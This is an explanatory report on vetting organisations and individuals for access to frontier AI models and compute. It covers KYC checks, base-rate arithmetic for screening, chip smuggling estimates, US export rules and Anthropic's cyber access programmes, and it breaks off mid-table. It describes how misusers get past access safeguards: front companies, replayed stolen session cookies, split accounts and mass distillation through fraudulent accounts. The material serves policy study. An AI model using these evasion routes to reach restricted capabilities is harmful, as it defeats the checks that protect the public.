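# Vetting organisations or individuals for access to frontier AI models and compute

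## What is being screened, and how a check is judged

Chipmakers and cloud companies screen some of the customers who want compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. AI developers screen some of those who want access to their frontier models, the most capable current models. Much of the procedure comes from banking, where a know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a client is, who owns the client and how much risk the business carries. AI screening ranges from a photograph of a passport to a government's list of approved companies, and people who argue about whether it works often have different forms of it in mind.

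### Compute and models

Customers can buy chips or rent computing power from a cloud provider. A seller has little control over chips after delivery, but a cloud provider keeps the machines and can log and stop the work done on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies on this control in proposing know-your-customer (KYC) rules for large-scale cloud compute. Providers would log usage under unique identities and refuse unverified users any compute above a regulatory threshold.

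Access to a model comes in different grades. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into the aspect of the model that the developer shares (such as its outputs or training data), the style of access (querying, inspecting or retraining) and the group that receives it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study of outside safety testers, uses a scale from black-box access, where the user sends prompts and reads the answers, to white-box access, which includes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Most customers have black-box access or something close to it.

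How serious a vetting mistake is depends on the grade of access. A developer can close an account but cannot recall weights. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and as Hurel and colleagues recount, the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. After that, Meta's vetting of the researchers no longer limited who could use the model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, have no applicants to vet.

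### The misuse that suppliers want to stop

Cyberattacks are the best documented concern. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, hackers that the US government links to Russian foreign intelligence. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the group allegedly used AI at nearly every stage of operations against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. Weapons work is documented less often. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026) counted five cases in the same disclosure where individuals used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons, and six that involved software for conventional weapons. These are Anthropic's findings about its own customers. Anthropic's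 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also warns that the company picked the cases because they were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to how common such misuse is.

Suppliers bar some users because of their ties to a state, regardless of what they request. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute would block sanctioned entities, among others, and Anthropic refuses to sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

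Another concern is copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is normal when both models belong to the same company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. CNA reported that by September Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges to operators it linked to Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to the allegation.

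Filtering requests without checking who sends them is not enough to stop this misuse, because a harmful request can look the same as a legitimate one. In the case of copying, the sample prompt that Anthropic published asks for careful data analysis, and thousands of honest customers might send something like it. Only the repetition across hundreds of coordinated accounts reveals the campaign. In biology, a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may need the same answer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that broadly suppressing such capabilities could impede medicine and defensive research, and it recommends basing access on verified users and purposes. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of when models refuse biological questions, also counts over-refusal as a harm to legitimate science.

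### Who is vetted, and whether anyone checks

Much of the debate conflates two questions: whether the supplier vets an organisation or an individual, and whether it checks the applicant's claims or only records them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes KYC as a way to verify "the identity and intent of clients", though a supplier can check a name against a watchlist, whereas intent shows, if at all, in what the customer later does. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls for every use of the most capable systems to be traceable to "an accountable party", which could be a company or a person.

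If the two questions stay apart, four cases result.

Vetting screens an organisation by checking its claims. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that in June 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it should not become the norm.

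Some screening checks an individual's claims. For example, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) described Anthropic's preparations to ask some users for a government-issued identity document and, in some cases, a selfie.

An organisation seeking access may give the AI laboratory its own description of what it plans to do. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, a sceptical essay from a libertarian think tank, describes a hypothetical company that wants an enterprise contract with a laboratory. The company states how many accounts it wants, what share of them will do cybersecurity work and roughly what that work is.

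*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes secure computing environments for hazardous biological data, which researchers would enter under agreements that limit them to public-interest projects. An individual researcher who signs such an agreement makes an attestation, which is a signed statement of fact or intent that the recipient relies on without necessarily checking it.

These cases describe individual claims better than whole programmes, because one programme can involve several kinds of claim. The pathogen-data proposal also demands strong proof of identity, so it would verify who a researcher is but rely on the researcher's promise about purpose. This mixture is probably typical. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing are trusted access programmes, which give approved users capabilities that ordinary accounts lack. Biometric Update's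 *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* finds identity verification, monitoring and revocation in both. Each developer decides for itself who qualifies. *BioTIER* lists the difficulty of verifying "intent, not just identity" among the obstacles to any trusted access programme in biology.

### Five kinds of misuser

A check can catch a misuser only if the information it examines contains something false or suspicious, and misusers differ a good deal in what signs of this kind they leave.

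The simplest case is a dishonest applicant who uses their own name. The passport is genuine and the face matches it. If the applicant has no record of wrongdoing, the only false part of the application is its purpose, and suppliers often don't ask about that. Identity verification can't distinguish this applicant from an honest one, but it helps with deterrence because it gives the supplier a name to ban and the police a name to look for.

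Someone using a false identity gives forged, borrowed or invented details, which a document check may detect. Anthropic reported that operators of fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, and it has since strengthened verification on all three.

A front company is a registered company that hides the real user or purpose. Its registration can be valid, so the checker has to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the business. Enforcing Anthropic's ban on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies depends on knowing who owns the customer. Commercial proxy services raise a related problem because they resell access to people the developer never sees.

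A company check, however strict, would not catch an insider at a genuine organisation, because the employer is what it claims to be. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) raises the possibility that even approved safety evaluators could, in extreme cases, misuse the extra access their work requires. One response is to have the employer monitor its own staff. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Anthropic began a public test in November 2026 of a system that looks for misuse across many requests and alerts the customer's security team. The team reviews the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic cannot read the prompts. This suits an employer who wants to catch a rogue employee, but it would be much less useful against a front company, where the reviewers would be working with the misusers.

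Someone using stolen credentials never applies for access. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains how malware on a customer's computer copies the session cookie, the token that keeps a browser logged in. An attacker who replays the cookie resumes a session that is already logged in, without having to enter a password or second factor. Resellers pool such logins and sell access below the retail price. Even if the supplier vetted the account holder flawlessly, the information it gathered describes the victim rather than the attacker.

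These categories sometimes overlap. An employee who lends a login to a friend is partly an insider and partly a source of borrowed credentials, and a proxy network may use several methods at once.

### Detection rate, false positive rate and base rate

Three quantities describe how a check performs. The detection rate, *s*, is the share of misusers whom the check flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of legitimate applicants whom it flags. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all applicants who intend misuse.

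Misusers whom the check flags make up *sp* of all applicants. Legitimate applicants make up 1 − *p* of the total, and the check flags a fraction *f* of them. The share of flagged applicants who really are misusers is therefore

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A check's positive predictive value is the share of the people it flags who actually intend misuse. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000,000 people apply, 100 of them intend misuse, and a check flags 90% of those 100 and 1% of everyone else. The check would flag 90 people who intend misuse and 9,999 who don't, so its positive predictive value would be about 0.9%.

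| | Flagged | Admitted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misusers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate applicants | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All applicants | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged applicants, or 0.9%, are misusers, even though the check looks excellent by its two error rates. For misusers to make up half of the flagged group, the check could wrongly flag only 90 legitimate applicants, about one in 11,000.

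The low base rate is the main reason so many flags are false. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) applies the same formula to a detector of AI-generated images, with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate. If one image in a hundred is synthetic, about 48% of the flagged images are truly synthetic. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American scientific review of lie detectors as a security screen, considers 10,000 employees of security agencies, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than any in field use. Between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed would be innocent of spying. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. Across the range of cases the Council examined, the base rate made more difference than the accuracy of the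 test.

A 1% false positive rate is ordinary in at least one neighbouring field, the detection of computer intrusions. Stefan Axelsson applied the base-rate argument to that field in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates near 1%. A supplier that cannot make its check more accurate can only move the threshold, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In another of the National Research Council's examples, a test strict enough to find 16 of 20 serious violators among 10,000 employees also flags about 1,600 innocent employees.

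Checking may still be worthwhile despite these errors. In the worked example, the check kept out 90 of 100 misusers. If one of them would have released a pathogen, 9,999 wrongful flags might be acceptable, provided that a flag led to further questions and not outright refusal. But because most flags in the example are wrong, a flag alone is not enough to conclude that an applicant is a misuser.

The National Research Council observes that nobody knows the actual base rate in any screening situation, though one can set rough bounds. For AI, the rate surely varies with the kind of access offered. A programme that advertises restricted hacking capabilities may attract more criminals per thousand applicants than an ordinary chatbot does, and also more professional defenders. The base rate also doesn't measure how much harm each bad actor does. By Anthropic's figures, the operation it linked to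 Alibaba drew roughly 43,000 exchanges per fraudulent account, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the campaigns it disclosed in February.

### Detecting, deterring and displacing

A check detects misusers when it flags them as they apply. It deters when someone who would have misused the system gives up, and displaces when that person goes to another account, supplier or method instead. Of the last two, only deterrence removes the threat, but they look much the same to the supplier because no application arrives in either case.

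Deterrence can work even where detection is poor. The National Research Council thought that a polygraph programme so lenient that almost nobody fails would probably still deter some spies, particularly if they did not know how lenient it was. But it was struck by how little scientific evidence existed about what produces or inhibits deterrence. An AI supplier that credits its identity check with deterring criminals is likewise making a plausible claim with little evidence, unless it has data of its own.

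There is more evidence of displacement. Anthropic reports that when it bans an account in one of the proxy networks, a new one takes its place, and that a single network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A misuser can also look for a laxer supplier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists inconsistent customer verification and leakage through open-weight models among the current gaps at cloud and compute providers. Criminals have used freely available models for years. Hurel and colleagues note that WormGPT, a 2023 tool for phishing and malware, ran on one called GPT-J 6B. Displacement makes a would-be attacker less dangerous if they end up with a much weaker model. If they find an equally capable one elsewhere, the first supplier's record improves but nobody is safer.

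The number of rejections doesn't show how many misusers applied or how many the check caught. In the worked example, the check would flag about 10,000 of the million applicants even if none were misusers, and chance could shift that total by a hundred or so. With 100 misusers among the applicants, it flags 10,089. A far worse check, which finds only 10 of the 100, flags 10,009. A manager who sees only the total could not tell these situations apart, and the misusers who got through are among nearly a million ordinary customers.

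Someone who passes a check may still be a risk. The National Research Council found that many officials who ran polygraph programmes believed that whoever passed was safe, and it cited Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, as a counterexample. Three polygraph tests in that time, under the kind of protocol the bureau used, would most likely have missed him. AI developers have not always shown that their controls work either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise of KYC screening for users with high output needs, but scores the same company at 0% for proof that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

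Bans after admission partly show how many misusers a check lets through. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which had passed whatever checks applied at sign-up. That figure is a minimum because it excludes accounts that neither the company's automated safeguards nor its investigators noticed, and their number can't be inferred from the 832. To estimate a detection rate, someone has to send in applicants whose true purpose is known beforehand, such as an undercover tester with an invented company, and count how many get through.

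## Checking companies that buy or rent AI chips

Most of the evidence on how well customer checks work for compute comes from cases of chip smuggling. This evidence is hard to interpret because a smuggled chip may have passed several companies' checks or none. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to carry out know-your-customer checks, a procedure adapted from banking. At the time, cloud providers had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips.

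### The check, step by step

Most customers would not face the full check, because it applies only above a threshold of computation. Egan and Heim measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. They suggest starting at roughly the amount used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Customers on that scale normally negotiate with a sales team and reserve thousands of chips in advance, so the provider knows about them early. The provider would track other customers' total chip-hours and set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

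The provider first checks that the company exists. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, articles of association, and the names of its directors and senior managers, then compares them with government registries at home and abroad. Egan and Heim expect companies to have little trouble providing these documents, since banks require much the same ones.

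Finding the beneficial owners takes more work. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. The provider would record each beneficial owner's full name, any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. Five partners with 20% each could own a company outright without any of them reaching the 25% threshold. The provider would then have to rely on the vaguer test of substantial control, which someone can also evade by having a nominee director front for them.

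The provider next checks the customer against government lists. The Treasury publishes the names of people and organisations under sanctions, and the Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. A match is simple to act on, but a company registered last month will not be on any list. Egan and Heim therefore add less conclusive warning signs, such as a director affiliated with a research institute in a country of concern, heavy data traffic to and from that country, funding of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. Many legitimate companies would show one of these signs. Under the proposal, the provider would report such customers to the government, and a customer with unexplained funding might get the chance to explain it before losing access.

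The customer also describes in general terms what it wants the compute for, and the provider asks about anyone the customer will sublet it to. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can easily collect such statements but will struggle to verify them, so they propose that the provider keep monitoring customers after admitting them. If a customer said it would run an existing model for its users, but its usage starts to look like training a new one, the provider asks again.

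Finally, the provider keeps records of whom it admitted and refused for investigators to consult later, and the government can order it to pause or end a customer's access. Heim and Egan's (2023) submission to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, makes this the main argument for controlling rented compute more precisely than sold chips. The provider can also repeat the check for as long as the contract runs.

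Egan and Heim also used banking to identify how customers would be likely to evade the checks. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. A compute customer could similarly split a large project among several accounts or providers. One provider can look for a single customer behind many accounts, but it would have to share information with competitors to spot a customer who has spread the work between companies, and US antitrust law may restrict that. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, would let two providers discover the customers they share without revealing the others. Egan and Heim also want the government to collect regional totals of rented compute every six months, since a sudden rise just below the threshold might indicate structuring.

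Shell companies are harder to check. Egan and Heim hoped a US ownership-disclosure rule due to start in January 2024 would help, but they expected determined actors to keep hiding. They suggested that government investigators spot-check individual firms, since so few companies buy compute at this scale. This is probably the scheme's most useful suggestion, because it doesn't depend on documents the applicant supplies.

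The threshold also lets through small specialised models, some of which already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Providers earn money from the customers they are supposed to refuse, so they have an incentive not to comply. Few banks complied with the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, when American regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

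### What a cloud provider can see

A provider can check what a customer says about its work without reading the customer's code or data. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what information providers already collect.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
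|---|---|---|
| Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip and its memory work | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

The billing record is enough to cap what a customer can have done. If a customer rents *N* chips with a peak speed of *P* operations per second for *t* seconds, and the chips run at a fraction *u* of their peak, the total is

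*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *t*.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. On the same assumptions, a customer with 200 chips would need about 74 years. A provider checking only for frontier training can therefore ignore nearly all its customers. It should still record the rate of use as well as the total, because a developer could train part of a model with one provider, then move it to another before either total looked alarming.

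Identifying what kind of work the chips are doing is less reliable. Large-scale training keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little external traffic. Software can learn to recognise these patterns. One classifier cited by Heim and colleagues distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using data from a collection of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt it would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Work that a customer deliberately disguises would be harder still to identify.

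None of this information shows what a model is for. A provider may be able to tell that a customer trained a very large model, but not whether the training data was about proteins or poetry. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas built into some chips, might one day let customers prove particular facts about a job while keeping the rest secret, though Heim and colleagues note that nobody has fully validated it in commercial use. Until then, providers have to rely on what customers say about intended use, with the usage record as a rough check.

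### The American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, came closest to creating the general duty that Egan and Heim wanted with its proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have imposed KYC, monitoring and reporting duties on US cloud providers and their foreign resellers, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. According to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the Secretary of Commerce could also have imposed "special measures", including outright prohibitions, on particular customers or whole foreign jurisdictions.

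The proposed identity checks applied to foreign customers, but Heim and colleagues wanted record-keeping and verification to cover domestic ones too, at least at frontier scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security left basic matters open, including the minimum standard of verification, on which it asked for public comment. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim but argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective. The Bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal had two legal bases, Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and an order on malicious cyber activity from Trump's first term.

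Commerce has tried approving chip recipients in advance. Suppliers can ship to a validated end user, an organisation that the government has vetted once, without seeking a separate licence for each shipment. Commerce has a version of this scheme for data centres, which it revised as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule also required licences for advanced chips and for the weights of the most capable models.

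Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, although people often describe it as repealed. Commerce had announced a repeal without taking the formal steps. Its refusal to enforce the rule had nonetheless set aside, in practice, the rule's licensing requirements and its changes to other parts of the export regulations.

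A replacement has been slow to arrive. Commerce sent a rule for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The department had promised a "more streamlined framework" in its regulatory agenda, but Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) described the withdrawn draft as requiring US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. An official called the draft preliminary. In June, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, Commerce said it had closed a potential loophole through which advanced chips could reach arms-embargoed countries via third countries.

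The most explicit customer check is in a rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The Commerce Department used to presume it would refuse licences to export these chips to China. It now decides case by case, provided that the exporter certifies a list of facts. Some of these concern American supply. For example, the computing power exported to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received in the same product.

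The rest concern the buyer and, if the buyer is a cloud company, its customers. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them. It must also name any intended remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places, or whose parent company is based in one of them. A cloud company that receives the chips must get permission before giving an undisclosed user model weights trained on them.

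The rule's operative text requires the exporter only to obtain a description of the receiving company's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and forward it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. This is weaker than the preamble, which refers to "rigorous" KYC procedures at the receiving company, and than the Bureau's statement to the press that the Chinese purchaser must have adopted customer screening. The Bureau says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certification, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule sets no schedule for inspecting a buyer's screening.

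The rule requires an independent laboratory to test samples from every shipment before export, to verify that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. By contrast, the information about who will use the chips initially comes from the buyer.

The licences have been controversial. Republic World's *US Senators Push Tougher China AI Chip Curbs Amid National Security Concerns* reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks had alleged that Nvidia received approval to ship hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese entities, some with reported military ties. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence.

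Another rule, in force since 19 November 2026, indirectly covers rented compute. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that certain shipments need a licence if they go to an overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or some other countries. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, therefore has a legal reason to check its tenants' beneficial owners.

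Congress may go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled equipment where it finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Eastland reported that, in early December 2026, three other bills were being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

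The third, the Chip Security Act, deals with what happens to chips after they are sold. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, location signals from the chips, and attestations as ways a company could show where its chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

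Much depends on which option Commerce chooses. A smuggler who signed a false statement to get the chips will also sign a false statement about their location. Inspections have a weakness too, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The House committee's March 2026 text calls for "periodic" audits, and a company that knows when the auditors are coming can arrange what they find.

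### End-use statements, and how buyers get round them

An end-use statement is an organisation's signed declaration of who will use controlled goods and for what. The seller relies on it when deciding whether it may ship the goods, and keeps it on file to show later that it asked. If the statement is false, prosecutors can use it as evidence. But once the goods have shipped, the seller usually can't see whether they are used as declared.

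The directors of a front company register it outside China, open a bank account, and sign a statement that the servers are for a local data centre. After delivery, brokers ship the servers elsewhere. A reseller has an even better cover story, because resellers normally buy more than they can use. The first reseller in a chain may also be honest but fail to ask enough about the second.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips through uncredentialed companies, as small parts of much larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

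A seller can test an end-use statement by checking whether the buyer could physically do what it says. Thousands of servers need a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity. In the biggest case so far, prosecutors say the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use the quantities it ordered. In March 2026 the Justice Department accused several people at Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company, which sent them on to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises the indictment, which explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch infers from other passages that at least half of the total did. No court had ruled on the charges when Epoch wrote.

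If the charges are true, a better customer questionnaire at Supermicro would have made little difference. The defendants worked for the seller and, according to the indictment, the front company ordered servers at their direction. A customer check works only if the person doing it wants to know the answer. This case needed a check by someone outside the sale, and the government did put a hold on shipments to the pass-through company at some point well before the charges became public.

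The Hao Global case is better established than the alleged Supermicro diversion because it ended in a plea deal. Epoch counts 1,776 H100 chips in the Hao Global case, and the plea deal indicates that they reached China. The alleged Supermicro diversion involved about eighty times as much computing power.

Epoch's evidence on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, comes from journalists rather than an indictment. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, and Epoch's model allows that none of them went to China. C4ADS cites Megaspeed as an example of opaque ownership.

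Inspection before or after delivery does not always prevent diversion either. Epoch quotes a report about a broker known as William, who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. Epoch counts William's 2,400 chips as diverted and excludes attempts known to have failed, so the visit apparently did not stop the deal.

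### How many chips got past the controls

Epoch estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch estimated the total from two sides. On the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that figure to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. If investigators have found 100,000 chips, a detection rate of 80% implies 125,000 in all, and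 a rate of 10% implies a million. Epoch used a median detection rate of about 25%, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in the grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bring chips in without a dealer. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the export side. Epoch averaged random draws from the two distributions to reach its final range. Averaging narrowed the range somewhat, so the published interval may look more precise than either estimate.

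The two sides agree reasonably well but are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The dealer method also derives from an earlier estimate. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called its data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch, CNAS estimated the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

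Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. This gap is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates of smuggling, though it does not identify any smuggler.

These figures measure leakage past the export controls as a whole, so they cannot show that customer checks fail most of the time, although they are sometimes read that way. Calculating a failure rate for checks would require knowing how many dishonest buyers applied and how many of them sellers turned away. Epoch's database leaves out attempts known to have failed, so it does not include front companies that sellers rejected. Epoch's 25% "detection rate" does not measure customer checks either, because it is the share of diverted compute that eventually comes to light, often long after the sale.

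The volume of chips also doesn't show how many times checks failed. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for roughly 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's table. If sellers had turned away 98 of 100 front companies, China could still have received almost as many chips through the other two, provided they were large enough. The concentration does suggest that a few very large buyers could merit extra scrutiny, such as site visits that would be too expensive to make for every customer.

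The amount of smuggling also depends on demand. Allen testified to Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, when the US tightened its controls; industry sources told him that it was under way by early 2024. In April 2025 Commerce restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in the following three months. Epoch's estimate also excludes Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, which US rules generally allowed when the estimate was published. A company that can legally rent an H100 in Malaysia has less reason to smuggle one. If the November 2026 rule prevents some of that renting, smuggling could rise even as customer checks improve.

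## Checking organisations that want restricted models

Unlike a chip seller, the developer of a restricted model can still block requests and close accounts after giving a customer access. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on these safeguards as well as on the initial check.

Both companies' most detailed admission procedures are for cybersecurity. They block or refuse many requests from ordinary accounts that either a professional tester or a criminal might make, but they relax these safeguards for organisations they have approved.

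### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had also developed ways to exploit many of them without human help. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

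The project was meant to let defenders fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost was unlikely to prevent a chosen organisation from taking part.

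In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access too.

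This criterion measures how much good access would do. It doesn't directly measure the risk that the organisation will misuse the model. It probably screens out front companies quite well, because software that millions of people depend on is hard to fake. It protects less against insiders, since organisations of this kind tend to have many employees and contractors.

Choosing partners this way also becomes impractical as numbers grow. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need advanced cyber capabilities, and most of them are not well known. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, turning away an attacker would only give defenders more time.

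### Applying to Anthropic

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with an expanded Cyber Verification Program that organisations apply to join. Existing Glasswing members move to its highest tier and need no new approval for current models. The details below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means simulating an attack on a system with its owner's permission, and a red team is a group that does this.

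| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
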